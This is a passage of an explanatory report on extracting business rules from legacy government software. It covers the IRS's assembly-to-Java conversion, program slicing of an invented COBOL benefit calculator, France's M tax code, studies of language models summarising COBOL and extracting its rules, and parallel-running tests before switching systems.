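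4. When the translator met something it couldn't handle, it reported the problem. An engineer told it how to treat that case and ran it again, until no problems remained.
5. The tool converted the result into Java.

The group could check any part of the translation, down to a single subroutine. Engineers saved the mainframe's memory just before and just after the old subroutine ran. They loaded the "before" copy into the translated subroutine, ran it, and compared the resulting memory with the "after" copy, byte by byte. They could also record the path each version took through its instructions and compare the two line by line.

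This check is stricter than an ordinary test, which compares final results such as a taxpayer's refund. Two programs can produce the same refund by chance, but they are much less likely to match by chance on every byte of memory. In May 2016 Milholland told Congress that the tool was a "technological breakthrough", and the IRS later obtained a patent.

### Copying a program without learning its rules

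The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for federal agencies, assessed the tool in October 2015, seven months before Milholland's testimony. He didn't mention MITRE's findings in his written statement. MITRE concluded that the tool would not meet the performance requirements on the project's schedule. It also found that the tool would reproduce the old data structures and tangled design, making the Java needlessly complex and impossible to maintain, and that the converted Java did not adequately capture the business rules in the old code.

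The third finding doesn't imply that the Java gave wrong answers, because a translation can reproduce a program's results exactly without stating the rule behind them. As an invented example, suppose an assembly program checks one byte of a taxpayer's record and skips adding a late-payment penalty if the byte equals 2. An accurate Java translation would check the same byte and skip the same step. Engineers could run both programs on a million accounts and find no difference, but they still wouldn't know that the byte records whether the taxpayer lives in a disaster area, that 2 means the IRS has postponed the deadline there, or which law allows the postponement. Someone would have to find out all three to write the rule down as "taxpayers in a declared disaster area owe no penalty until the postponed deadline".

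The translator and the byte-by-byte check both deal with what the instructions do to memory, so people can use them without knowing what the bytes mean. For example, if the original programmer planted an error to keep out a certain kind of account, the translated program only has to stop where the old one did, and an engineer can arrange that without knowing which kind of account it was.

An exact copy also keeps the mistakes. If CMS had translated its dialysis software this way in 2019, the new version would have gone on deducting 21 cents where it should have deducted 50, and every byte would have matched. The tool would not document or explain the rules it translated. Of the four questions in the previous section, the translated Java would help staff answer only what the system will do with a particular case.

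Two later assessments dealt mainly with maintenance. In December 2016 the IRS's Applications Development staff reported that the translated Java for Run 12 was more complex than either the original assembly or ordinary Java. To maintain it, programmers would also have to learn how IBM mainframes work, which removed one of the main reasons for leaving assembly language. In July 2017 the consulting firm Deloitte recommended that the IRS not put the translated code into use, but keep it as an aid for people writing new code.

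The IRS's internal reviewers were not neutral, since their department went on to run the conversion that replaced Wang's. But the two outside reviews reached similar conclusions, and MITRE had raised the problem of business rules two years before the IRS acted on it.

### Reading the code one scenario at a time

In September 2017 the IRS decided not to use the translated Java and adopted what it called a scenario-based approach, a five-step process. Roughly, going by TIGTA's account and an interview that Darrell White, the executive in charge of CADE 2, gave to Temin at Federal News Network in late 2020, the steps are:

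1. Choose a scenario, which is a real event in a taxpayer's account such as an assessment, a payment or an adjustment.
2. Find the old code that handles the event and divide it into "Building Blocks", groups of lines with a common function.
3. Work out what each block does and document its rules. The IRS calls this logic harvesting. The Java from the Auto-Translator Tool serves as one of the inputs.
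4. Hand the rules to a design team that includes senior Java developers, who decide how the new program should carry them out.
5. Write the Java and test it in increments.

White said the harvesting relied heavily on contractors, including retired staff who had come back. The IRS had looked at commercial products for the job and then designed its own method.

The project also needed "technical enablers", parts of the new program that have no counterpart in the old one, such as the code that connects a rule to the new database. The IRS estimated that these were equivalent to another 68,000 lines, bringing the total for the whole project to 214,000.

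The IRS wanted to keep everything the old system could do, rather than write new programs from the tax law. The old system contained decades of decisions about details that the law leaves open. Programmers working from the statute alone would have had to make those decisions again, and their results would have differed from the old ones in ways nobody intended. Reading the code avoids that problem, but logic harvesting can document a rule without explaining why it exists.

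### How long the reading took

The IRS divided the work into ten-week periods and set a target for each. TIGTA published the results for the first eight.

| Period | Dates | Target (lines converted) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January–April 2018 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| 2 | April–June 2018 | 3,500 | 1,824 |
| 3 | June–August 2018 | 7,000 | 4,179 |
| 4 | August–November 2018 | 4,000–5,000 | 4,032 |
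| 5 | November 2018–February 2019 | 5,000–6,500 | 5,048 |
| 6 | February–April 2019 | 6,000–7,500 | 3,786 |
| 7 | April–June 2019 | 7,500–11,000 | 4,570 |
| 8 | June–September 2019 | 8,500–12,500 | 538 |

In the body of its audit, TIGTA wrote that the project missed every target from the second period to the eighth, but in an appendix it marked the fourth and fifth as met because the results just reached the bottom of the target ranges. Over all eight periods, the teams converted 24,982 lines against a minimum target of 42,500.

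The main bottleneck was the design work before the Java coding. The IRS had not identified enough Building Blocks in the old code, so the architects couldn't give the developers complete designs. Managers also admitted that they had known too little about the project's complexity to judge which skills it needed. When they made their first estimates, in fiscal year 2017, they didn't know how much effort the work would take. TIGTA's auditors looked for precedents and found only one private company that had successfully converted assembly code to Java, and its program had 10,000 lines.

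The figure for the eighth period was very low partly because the IRS had stopped most of the conversion to build up a stock of Building Blocks, develop technical enablers and train new staff. It had also won approval for 40 more people and reorganised the teams so that developers worked more closely with the people harvesting the logic. By June 2020, four periods later, the total had reached 68,184 lines, or 47% of the old code in the two programs. The IRS converted nearly 11,000 lines per period over those four periods, compared with about 3,100 before. The new staff must account for some of the improvement, but the pattern suggests that much of the early delay came from working out what the old code did.

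Other delays had nothing to do with understanding the code. The 2017 tax law added five months because other programmers had to make extensive changes to the Master File while the project was converting it. The government shutdown of 2018–19 added another five by delaying new staff. In 2020, pandemic legislation took eight people off the project. The expected end of development moved from August 2021 to September 2022 and then to April 2023.

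By October 2021 the IRS had finished 78.7% of the full 214,000 lines, including the technical enablers, according to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project's Estimation Methodology Aligns with Best Practices* (2022). In July 2022 Sieger said over 90% of the core code had been converted. Two months later the IRS listed CADE 2 and the retirement of the Master File as suspended projects, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). It kept testing the two converted programs and was still comparing them with the old ones at the time of TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024).

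### Are the rules easier to find in the new Java?

The IRS had rejected translation largely because the result would be hard to read and maintain. In July 2020, a contractor finished an independent review of CADE 2 that Congress had required, and raised a similar concern about the IRS's new Java code. Programmers had written the business rules into the code, in a complicated design, and the contractor warned that interpreting, changing and tracing those rules would be nearly as cumbersome as in the old system.

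The reviewer recommended that the IRS "externalize" the rules where possible, by putting them in a separate program or describing them in a form that people who don't write Java could understand and manage. The IRS had already run a small experiment with this and decided to continue it. It also drew up six actions to fill gaps in its documentation and had completed three by early 2022. It had started linking the documented requirements to the new system but didn't expect to finish until March 2024.

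Harvesting produces documents for the people who write the new program. If the IRS doesn't keep those documents up to date, the rules will again exist only in software.

In 2020, TIGTA examined 58 of the new Java files, about 42,000 lines, and found incomplete or missing opening comments in all of them. Fourteen had an empty comment field. The files followed the IRS's rules for writing declarations and statements, and the IRS said the missing comments did not affect how the programs ran but could make maintenance less efficient. Missing comments could also make it harder to find out why a rule is there.

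### Wang's case and White's reply

Wang thought the IRS had abandoned a solution it already had. In January 2020 he told Temin at Federal News Network that he and a team of seven had converted 90% of the Master File's code to Java for $2 million. According to Wang, the Java was to run beside the assembly code in the 2018 filing season and replace it in 2019. He later said 15 people using his method would have finished the job in two years. White's plan ran for six years, to 2024, with a large number of contractors.

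Milholland supported Wang in part. He said that the IRS was "literally at the stage of converting assembler to Java" when Wang left, and that it was frustrating to see what was possible not happening. But the figures of 90%, $2 million and 15 people all come from Wang. TIGTA mentions only that the IRS translated a portion of the code to see how much work the method would take. It is also unclear whether Wang's 90% refers to all 961,000 lines or to the two core programs, and how much of the translated code had passed the tests the IRS would require before using it to pay refunds.

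Wang's appointment ended in 2017 because it depended on a special pay authority that Congress had let lapse. The IRS tried to make him a permanent employee, but the approval came a week before his time was up, when he had already accepted another job. Milholland's appointment ended at about the same time, and the IRS dropped direct translation that September. The loss of direct translation's two leading supporters may have made the decision easier, but it can't explain MITRE's objections, which were made in 2015 while both men were still in their jobs.

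White called the technology "really genius" and said that the translated Java would run and do the same thing as the old code. He objected that it "looked a lot like the ALC", the IRS's abbreviation for assembly language code, and that the agency couldn't hire an ordinary Java programmer and expect that person to understand it. In Temin's summary, the IRS would have replaced code it could still deal with by code that no one could.

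Wang and White agreed that the copy could be exact, but disagreed about whether the IRS had to understand the rules before moving them. In the patent for Wang's method, the IRS engineers left separating the business rules from the rest of the processing to later "refinements" of the translated code. There is a good argument for translating first, because the agency would have had a complete working copy outside the old language early on. It could then have tidied the copy one subroutine at a time, checking after each change that the results were still the same. The copy would also have protected the IRS if the last assembly experts had retired before it finished harvesting the rules.

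But Wang's two years would have covered only the translation. Someone would still have had to work out the rules afterwards, which seems to have been the slow part of the IRS's project. Congress also changes tax law every year, so programmers would have had to alter the translated code long before anyone had tidied it. The IRS could have kept changing the assembly code and translating it again each year, but then it would have needed the same scarce assembly programmers.

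The independent review weakens White's side, because it suggests that the new Java was less of an improvement than he implied. He was still right about translation, because Wang's tool would have given the IRS a faithful copy of rules that few people understood, and the IRS would still have had to extract those rules. Whether the IRS should have used the copy as a stopgap is less clear. That depends on how much trouble an ordinary Java programmer would have had with it, and neither man gave Temin any measurements.

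Another agency facing the same choice could test both approaches before choosing one. It could translate one section of its old code, harvest the rules from a similar section and rewrite it, and then ask programmers who have never seen either section to update both for the same change in the law. Comparing the time they take and the mistakes they make would show how much harvesting the rules helps.

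## Extracting rules from old code by hand, by program analysis and with language models

The IRS needed large teams and several years to extract the logic from two programs. Another agency can follow roughly the same process in six steps. People can do every step by hand, but software can do much of the work of tracing the code, and a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code) can draft descriptions of the logic.

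1. List the programs that really run. A source library often holds retired programs and may lack one that somebody still runs every quarter. The schedule that starts the batch jobs is better evidence, and so are the logs for at least a full year, because some jobs run only at year end. Check that the source matches the copy in use. Include the tables of rates, the record layouts that programs share and any spreadsheets that staff use beside the system.
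2. Find the outputs that matter. These are the results that reach a person or another agency, such as the amount of a payment, the code for a refusal or the date a benefit ends.
3. Trace each output back to the lines that determine it. Programmers call this program slicing.
4. Separate policy from technical code, such as the lines that open files or count records. If someone could change a line, leave the program working and alter what a claimant receives, treat the line as policy until somebody shows that it isn't.
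5. Write each rule plainly, with its line numbers and one worked case, so that a reader who doesn't know COBOL can check it.
6. Have programme staff confirm the rule, by predicting the result of the worked case and citing the authority behind it. Programmers can usually confirm only what the code does.

### An invented example: 12 dollars for location 47

The program below is invented, and far shorter than a real one. It calculates a weekly unemployment benefit from a worker's wages in their best-paid quarter. A quarter has 13 weeks, so dividing those wages by 26 gives half the worker's average weekly pay in that quarter.

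```
1  MOVE CLAIMANT-NAME TO PRINT-NAME.
2  ADD 1 TO RECORD-COUNT.
3  COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT = HIGH-QTR-WAGES / 26.
4  IF WEEKLY-BENEFIT > 503
5      MOVE 503 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
6  IF LOCATION-CODE = 47
7      ADD 12 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
8  MOVE WEEKLY-BENEFIT TO PAYMENT-AMOUNT.
```

To slice this program for the payment amount, an engineer starts at line 8 and works backwards. Line 8 copies the weekly benefit, so the engineer looks for every line that sets the weekly benefit and finds lines 3, 5 and 7. Lines 5 and 7 run only under the conditions in lines 4 and 6, so those belong in the slice too. The wages and the location code come from the claim record, so the engineer either stops there or moves on to whichever program wrote the record. Lines 1 and 2 don't affect the payment, so the slice is lines 3 to 8.

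A person can follow a rule through eight lines of code without a tool. In a program of 20,000 lines, the six lines that matter may be hundreds of lines apart, but software can find them the same way, by tracing which line set a value and which condition allowed that line to run.

For a claimant in location 47 with wages of $13,000, the program divides the wages by 26 to get $500, which is under the $503 cap, then adds $12 and pays $512. If the programmer had applied the cap last, the claimant would get $503.

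| High-quarter wages | Location | Wages divided by 26 | Paid by this code | Paid if the cap came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,740 | 47 | $490 | $502 | $502 |
| $13,000 | 12 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| $13,000 | 47 | $500 | $512 | $503 |
| $15,600 | 47 | $600 | $515 | $503 |

So the order of the steps is also a rule. An analyst who listed "divide by 26", "no more than $503" and "add $12 in location 47" would have found every calculation but still not know what to pay the third claimant. Testing only the first claim would not reveal the problem, because that claimant gets $502 in either order. A faithful version would read: "Divide the wages by 26. If the result is more than $503, reduce it to $503. Then, if the location code is 47, add $12, even if this takes the benefit above $503."

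Small details of COBOL can also change the rule. In this style of code, a full stop ends an IF. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), a paper on a project to generate realistic COBOL for testing, calls the style error-prone and more common in real systems than an explicit end marker. Without the full stop at the end of line 5, lines 6 and 7 would become part of the IF on line 4, and only claimants above the cap could get the extra $12. The claimant with $13,000 would drop from $512 to $500. Field definitions matter too. If the weekly benefit has room only for whole dollars, COBOL drops the cents unless the programmer asks it to round, so wages of $13,025 give $500 instead of $500.96.

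Programme staff could probably cite a statute for the division and the cap. No manual mentions location 47, so staff who rely on the manual will predict $500 for the third claim. Someone may remember what the $12 was for, but if nobody does, the rule is unexplained as well as undocumented.

### What a slice can miss

An engineer can ask for two kinds of slice. A static slice contains every line that could affect the output for any claim, which is what a list of rules requires. A dynamic slice contains only the lines that affected one particular claim, which would be lines 3 and 8 for the claimant in location 12. A dynamic slice is useful for explaining a decision to the person who received it, but this one would not have revealed location 47.

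Tools can also leave out lines that belong in the slice. COBOL lets two names refer to the same characters in memory, as the dialysis record layout did for condition codes 73 and 74. If a program sets a value under one name and reads it under the other, a tool that follows only names will miss the link. A slice of one program can miss rules in other programs, as a slice of the dialysis Pricer in 2019 would have missed the network deduction in FISS. The IRS's assembly code is even harder to slice because it changes itself as it runs.

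### The French income tax

France's income tax is a rare case in which outsiders tried to reproduce a government calculation from published code and recorded what was missing. The Public Finances Directorate calculates the tax with about 92,000 lines of rules in M, a language it designed in 1990. It published most of those rules after several information requests. M is easy to read for old government software because each variable has a plain description and a rule can only set a variable or raise an error. Even so, *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) explains that a taxpayer could not reproduce the calculation from the published rules.

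One missing part was the driver, the program that runs the rules. In the 1990s the directorate needed calculations involving more than one year's return, which M could not express. It lacked the expertise to extend M, its own language, so it wrote these calculations in C, a general-purpose language. By 2020 the driver had grown to 35,000 lines. It could run the rules several times for one household, for example with a group of tax credits switched off, and carry figures from one run into the next. The directorate kept this code private because it feared that someone might exploit a security flaw in it. The driver was part of the tax calculation, though an engineer separating policy from technical code might well have classed it as technical.

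The published files also didn't explain exactly how M behaves. When a taxpayer leaves a box blank, M gives it the value "undefined". Adding a number to an undefined value gives the number, but multiplying the two gives undefined, and a rule whose condition is undefined produces an undefined result. Merigoux and colleagues give a simplified rule that grants a larger tax break to households with more than two children and a minimum break to everyone else. If the box for children is blank, comparing it with two would give undefined, and so the tax break would be undefined too. The rule avoids this by testing "children + 0", which turns a blank into zero. If a programmer deleted the "+ 0" because it looked redundant, households that left the box blank would lose the minimum break.

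M also rounds in an unusual way. For a positive amount, it adds 0.50005 instead of the usual 0.5 and then drops the decimals, so 100.49996 becomes 101 instead of 100.

Merigoux and colleagues took more than a year to work out this behaviour. They began with the directorate's simplified online simulator. Once the rules were public, they made up test cases, typed them into the simulator by hand and adjusted their version of M until the answers agreed. This persuaded the directorate to take them seriously and let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, provided they took nothing away. They then rewrote the driver's logic in a small new language. Their version matched the old system on all 476 usable cases from the directorate's tests, but they had not received the tests for returns adjusted after an audit. By the time they published, the directorate had formally approved starting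 to replace its old compiler with theirs.

An agency extracting its own rules can already run the system, read all the source and question the people who maintain it, whereas the French team had to work to get that access. The agency should still include the compiler and its settings in its list of programs, because a new version in another language will not reproduce their behavior unless somebody writes it down.

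The French team also measured how much the tax program shrinks from its original 656,020 instructions when a reader needs only some of its results. Their compiler removes instructions that can't affect the chosen outputs. They call this optimisation, but it is close to slicing. Part of the reduction comes from the compiler also simplifying arithmetic.

| Inputs a household may fill in | Outputs kept | Instructions left |
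|---|---|---|
| 2,459 | 10,411 | 129,683 |
| 2,459 | 11 | 99,922 |
| 228 | 11 | 4,172 |
| 3 | 1 | 553 |

Cutting the outputs from 10,411 to 11 removed less than a quarter of the remaining instructions, presumably because most of the rules feed into the final tax. Limiting the inputs removed far more. Computing the tax for a couple who report only their marital status and two salaries took just 553 instructions. A benefit system with one main output, the weekly payment, may behave the same way, so engineers should slice by type of claimant as well as by output.

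### Early tests of language models on MUMPS and assembly code

Slicing finds the relevant lines, but someone still has to explain what they mean, and people hope language models can do that. MITRE, which had assessed the IRS's translation tool in 2015, ran an early test on real legacy languages. In *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*, Diggs, Doyle and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Mixtral write comments for 78 files of MUMPS and 12 files of assembly code. The MUMPS came from a public version of the Veterans Health Administration's record system, and Walmart had published the assembly code.

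When MITRE researchers asked models to add comments to code, the models often rewrote the code as well. The researchers therefore replaced each original comment with a labelled placeholder and asked the models only for the text to put there. Experts in each language then rated the models' comments and the original programmers' comments for truth, completeness, readability and usefulness, without using any automatic score.

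The results differed sharply between the languages. On MUMPS, GPT-4 Turbo scored 9.1 out of 10 for truth. On assembly code, Llama 3 scored 6.53 for truth, while the original programmers scored 7.31, and no model scored above 7 for anything except readability. The assembly experts also barely agreed with each other. Their reliability scores, where 1 means complete agreement, were between 0.12 and 0.22, compared with 0.65 to 0.89 for the MUMPS experts.

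Diggs and colleagues also looked for an automatic measure that could replace the experts' ratings, such as the complexity of the code or the overlap in wording between a model's comment and the original. None matched the ratings closely, with the highest correlation at 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match.

These models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The study also tested comments on individual lines, which is an easier task than rule extraction. If a model wrote "adds 12 to the weekly benefit" beside line 7 of the invented program, the comment would be correct, but it would not mention that the program adds the 12 after applying the cap. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) describes later work on longer outputs, including requirements documents and diagrams. The team found that models showed promise, but that the available performance measures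 still did not match experts' judgement of quality. It recommended using models on critical systems only in a "highly supervised manner".

### COBOL experiments in 2026

More recent experiments cover COBOL, and one uses Medicare's own code. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) tests models with questions about the CMS Pricer for hospital outpatient services, which is related to the dialysis Pricer. Each question came with between 32,000 and 512,000 tokens of code (a token is a word or piece of a word). Depending on the version of the test, the models chose from four answers or wrote their own, which a separate AI model marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was among the best.

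| Tokens of code supplied | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, choosing from four answers | 98.4% | 92.6% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Correct, writing the answer | 62.3% | 70.4% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 32.0% |

Rule extraction is much closer to the version of the test in which the model writes its own answers, because nobody gives it four candidate rules to choose from. Harsh marking may explain some of the gap between the two versions, but probably not all of it. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost about four points on Java code when it had to write its own answers, and more than 47 points on the Medicare COBOL.

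The position of the relevant code also affected accuracy. When Maharaj and colleagues put it at the start of 64,000 tokens of other COBOL, a small IBM model called Granite answered 16% of the open questions correctly, compared with 62% when the code came at the end. Larger models generally varied less. This is a good reason to slice the program first and give the model only the lines that affect one output, which removes most of the unrelated code that could lower its accuracy.

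Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, tested rule extraction directly. They wrote eight programs in COBOL and PL/SQL, a database language, each between 195 and 310 lines long. Seven imitated telephone company systems and one a bank. Together the programs contained 106 listed rules, 42 of which were implicit, meaning that a reader had to infer them from things like default values and error handling. A model extracted the rules, and the researchers compared its list with theirs using two measures:

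recall = listed rules that the model found ÷ all listed rules

precision = extracted rules that match a listed rule ÷ all extracted rules

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, achieved a mean recall of 92.3% and a mean precision of 90.2%. It found that a suspended customer could still place an order to disconnect, an exemption the code never stated explicitly. It did worst on a program for escalating faults, where it missed 3 of 13 rules. All three were time limits inside nested conditions. On the order-validation program it extracted 25 rules, while the researchers' list had 12. The researchers judged the extra rules plausible, so their list may have been incomplete.

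The recall figure is probably too high. GPT-4o drafted the list of correct rules from the code, and one person then edited it, so rules that models of that family tend to overlook may be missing from the list. The programs are also short and tidy. Ahmed and Galib wrote them by hand and admit that they lack the messiness of production code. In the *Spec2COBOLRot* project, experts with decades of experience similarly judged machine-written COBOL "arguably too clean", partly because it lacked the shared definitions that real systems pull in from other files and rarely gave one piece of memory two names.

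Even if the 92.3% figure is accurate, a model that found rules at that rate would miss more than 1,200 in a system with 16,000, the number that Minnesota counted for HealthMatch.

The same experiment gives some support to the IRS's decision to write rules down before rebuilding. When the models turned their extracted rules into new programs, the programs passed only 23% of the tests on average. Some of the failures were trivial, since a few programs wouldn't run at all. Two stronger models did worse with the same method because their attempts to fix failed tests broke rules that had been working. Programme staff can also read and correct a list of rules, which is hard to do with a failed program.

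### Catching the model's mistakes

A wrong rule may look as convincing as a right one. In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can write a fluent summary, be confident of it and completely misread the business logic. Some of them work at Infosys, an IT services company that uses models to summarise clients' code. The paper's method aims to pick out the summaries that most need expert review.

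Three models each summarise the same block of COBOL. A fourth model compares the summary Infosys would use with each of the other two, giving a verdict and a score out of 10 each time. A "disagree" verdict counts as zero, and the confidence score is the average of the two results. One full agreement and one disagreement average 5, which sends the summary to a person. The researchers also describe a penalty for two disagreements, but it can't change any result under their formula because the average is already zero.

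They also measure how predictable the summary's wording was to the model that wrote it, and separately check for code that the summary left out. The method is sensible for deciding what to review first, but agreement between models is weak evidence where they share a mistake. Three models could all describe the $12 for location 47 as a cost-of-living supplement because such payments usually are, although nothing in the code supports this.

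Colombo and colleagues also tried summarizing blocks of different sizes. Summaries of single instructions were long and useless, and summaries of whole programs hid important details. They settled on the paragraph, COBOL's name for a labelled group of statements. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) describes a related design, in which one model explains the code and another combines the explanations into a higher-level account. For the invented program, the summary "calculates a capped weekly benefit with a location adjustment" would be accurate, but a clerk couldn't use it to work out what the third claimant should get.

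Giving a model an old manual along with the code can make it understand the code less well. *Reversa* (2026), which proposes a way to turn legacy software into specifications, cites an experiment by William Macke and Michael Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so. An agency that doubts its manual should therefore have the model describe the code without it first, then compare the description with the manual, because the differences are also useful.

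### How cheap is it?

The claim that AI makes recovery cheap is partly true. Ahmed and Galib spent $5 to $18 in fees on each model they tried, for about 2,000 lines of code. Those fees covered writing and testing new programs as well as extracting rules. At those rates, a million lines would cost $2,500 to $9,000, which would barely pay for a person to read one large program.

Confirming the rules takes more work, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. If programme staff needed 15 minutes for each of 16,000 rules, they would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's time. Some rules would take far longer; location 47 might take someone a week in the archives. The few employees who know the answers also usually have other work.

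Omissions are a bigger problem, because staff can't confirm a rule that nobody showed them. Program analysis helps find omissions. Each drafted rule should cite the lines it came from, as the rules in Ahmed and Galib's system do, so that an engineer can cross those lines off the slice and work through the rest. If a draft for the invented program cited only lines 3, 4, 5 and 8, someone would still have to explain lines 6 and 7. This check doesn't catch a rule that cites the right lines but describes them wrongly, and it fails if the slice is incomplete.

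The independent evidence so far supports using models to draft rules from slices, with people checking every one, but not handing over the whole job. MITRE, which has no modernisation product to sell, recommends close supervision. IBM published the weak results on open questions even though it sells COBOL tools. Newer models will probably do better than the ones in these experiments, perhaps much better. But no experiment has had a model extract the rules of a working benefit system and programme staff check the list, so nobody yet knows how many rules a state would lose that way.

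### The plan to move Social Security off COBOL

In 2025 the US government considered a much faster approach. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to more than 65 million people and relies largely on COBOL programs to issue Social Security numbers, manage payments and calculate what each person is due. WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* reported that in March the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was assembling a group to move all of the agency's systems off COBOL within a few months. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, and the SSA did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

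AI's part in the plan is less certain than many retellings suggest. WIRED inferred that DOGE would probably need generative AI to translate so much code in the time available, but using it was not a stated part of the plan.

In 2017 SSA expected a similar modernisation to take five years, and it later paused the work because of the pandemic, according to Fast Feed's *What could possibly go wrong?*, a summary of a news report. SSA could reasonably hope to go faster per line than the IRS, which was converting assembly code without today's models. But a few months would leave little time for the findings to be confirmed by programme staff, who are the people who would notice a missing rule.

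One SSA technologist told WIRED that the danger went beyond wrong amounts to "not paying someone at all and not knowing about it". A crash is obvious within hours, but if a new system left out a rule like the one for location 47, the affected claimants would get $12 less a week, and many would have no reason to suspect they were due more.

ProPublica's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* reports that key members of the DOGE team took permanent jobs at SSA, including as its top technology officials. It also reports that Frank Bisignano, whom the Senate confirmed as commissioner in May 2025, had embraced DOGE's approach. A deadline of a few months for the COBOL plan would have fallen in 2025, but it isn't clear whether SSA moved any of its benefit calculations to a new language by then or has done so since.

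## Testing the new version against the old system

The usual way to find rules lost in a software rewrite is parallel running, in which staff feed the same cases to the old and new systems and look into every difference in the results. This can catch rules that nobody has listed, because the old system still applies them. If the new version of the invented benefit program leaves out the $12 for location 47, it will pay some claimants $12 less than the old one, and staff can see the gap without knowing what the $12 is for.

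### One night of parallel running

For a system that keeps accounts, one round of testing goes roughly like this:

1. Copy the records as they stood before the old system's nightly run, so that both systems start from the same balances.
2. Give both systems the same transactions, the same date and the same tables of rates.
3. Convert the two sets of results to one format.
4. Compare them field by field, including the fields that other programs read later.
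5. Group the differences by likely cause, investigate each group and decide what to do about it.
6. Make the fix and run the same night again, to check that the difference has gone and that the fix hasn't caused another.

Testers need to choose carefully which balances the new system starts from each day. Suppose it adds a wrong penalty on Monday and then carries on from its own records. Tuesday's balance will be wrong too, and staff will spend time investigating a second mismatch with the same cause. They can avoid this by copying the old system's records into the new one every night, but then they may miss errors that build up slowly, such as a wrong count of the weeks of benefit someone has used. An agency probably needs to test both ways.

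Differences in data format also complicate testing. Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told Nextgov/FCW that the agency had to sort out discrepancies such as whether Social Security numbers contained dashes (*IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says*). Such a difference affects no taxpayer, but it can produce a mismatch on every record and hide the mismatches that matter.

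### Deciding what a mismatch means

The IRS sorted the mismatches between its assembly code and the new Java into three classes, which TIGTA described in its 2024 audit:

- **ITPE Issues** are coding defects in the new Java. (ITPE is the Individual Tax Processing Engine, the Java version of the two core programs.)
- **IMF Issues** are problems with the logic or data in the old Individual Master File. Some are inconsistencies of format that stop the two outputs from matching but do no harm in the old system.
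- **Acceptable Differences** are mismatches that the IRS decides to leave alone. Staff still test the programs that use the output, to confirm that the difference does no damage there.

Some invented mismatches from the benefit program show how the sorting works.

| Case | Old system | New system | Cause | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages $13,000, location 47 | $512 | $503 | New code applies the cap last | Defect in the new code |
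| Any claimant | Number stored without dashes | Number stored with dashes | Old files mix two formats | Problem in the old data |
| Any claimant | Name in capitals | Name in mixed case | New code tidies names | Acceptable, if the program that prints letters can cope |
| Wages $13,025, location 12 | $500 | $500.96 | Old field has no room for cents | Not clear |

The last case could belong to any of the classes. A programmer might call the difference a defect in the new code, because the two systems have to match. Someone who had read a statute that mentions cents would call it a fault in the old system, and a manager with a deadline might accept a difference of 96 cents. The cause is the same under all three interpretations. Staff can't choose between them until they know what the law requires, and they can't learn that from comparing outputs alone.

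An agency should be most careful with the Acceptable Differences. The IRS's procedure sensibly excludes any difference that harms a later program, but this rule doesn't protect people. A claimant could get 96 cents less a week without any program being harmed. Each accepted difference changes what the system does, so it needs a written entry with the cause, the number of people it affects, the reason for accepting it and the name of the official who agreed. Without that entry, the agency will have a new undocumented rule on the day it switches over.

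### The IRS drops its entry test

The IRS's testing of the Java code had two stages. In the first, which the agency calls high-volume functional testing, staff compared the output files of the assembly and Java versions of each program and timed the Java version. The project team began charting unresolved defects in October 2022. In the second stage, parallel operations, both versions would process the same returns.

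Speed was one early problem. In October 2023, the engine was taking 4.6 hours to do filing-season work that it had to finish within three. After the team gave it four logical partitions instead of two (a partition is a share of a mainframe that behaves like a separate computer), it consistently met the limit.

The mismatches were harder to deal with. The engine had to complete 38 processing cycles without defects before parallel operations could begin. The plan was to start these in April 2024, run both systems until December and switch over in January 2025. In August 2023 the project team recorded a risk of not being ready, and by September it expected to fail the 38-cycle test because it couldn't fix the defects in the code and data formats in time.

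On 16 November 2023 the IRS's chief information officer orally approved a different approach. The team would test all the key cycles it had chosen, fix as many defects as it could and start in April anyway.

This approach has some merit, because live work contains combinations that no tester thinks of, and the old system would still issue the refunds. But if the two systems agree before parallel running starts, staff don't have to separate new mismatches from ones they already know about. The project's own briefing on the day of the decision listed this kind of problem among seven concerns. Staff would be working on defects from the earlier tests and from parallel running at the same time, and might not fix them fast enough to leave a period of stable running before January.

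The briefing also pointed out that a run from April to December would miss the peak of the filing season, so the engine would go through its first peak after it had taken over. Staff also wouldn't finish testing the year-end cycles before the switch, so they might be correcting those in mid-2025.

In December 2023 the IRS closed the risk in its tracking system and in its quarterly report to Congress. Project managers argued that they had a plan in place to deal with it. TIGTA objected that the defects were still there, so the IRS should have kept the risk open and told Congress about it. The IRS recorded a new risk about the defects in June 2024, after the auditors asked.

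In September 2024 Werfel announced that the old system would handle the 2025 filing season after all. According to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024), the two systems would run side by side through that season, and the IRS would switch to the new one in the summer. Werfel attributed the decision to "an abundance of caution" and added that a failed launch would have pulled staff away from the agency's other projects.

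The IRS had estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million (Government Executive, *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million*, 2024). According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), the agency had by then spent $2 billion on modernising the Master File, so the delay would have added at most 3.5% to its spending. That seems a fair price for testing the engine at peak volume while the old system was still paying the refunds.

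### What a 99% match rate can mean

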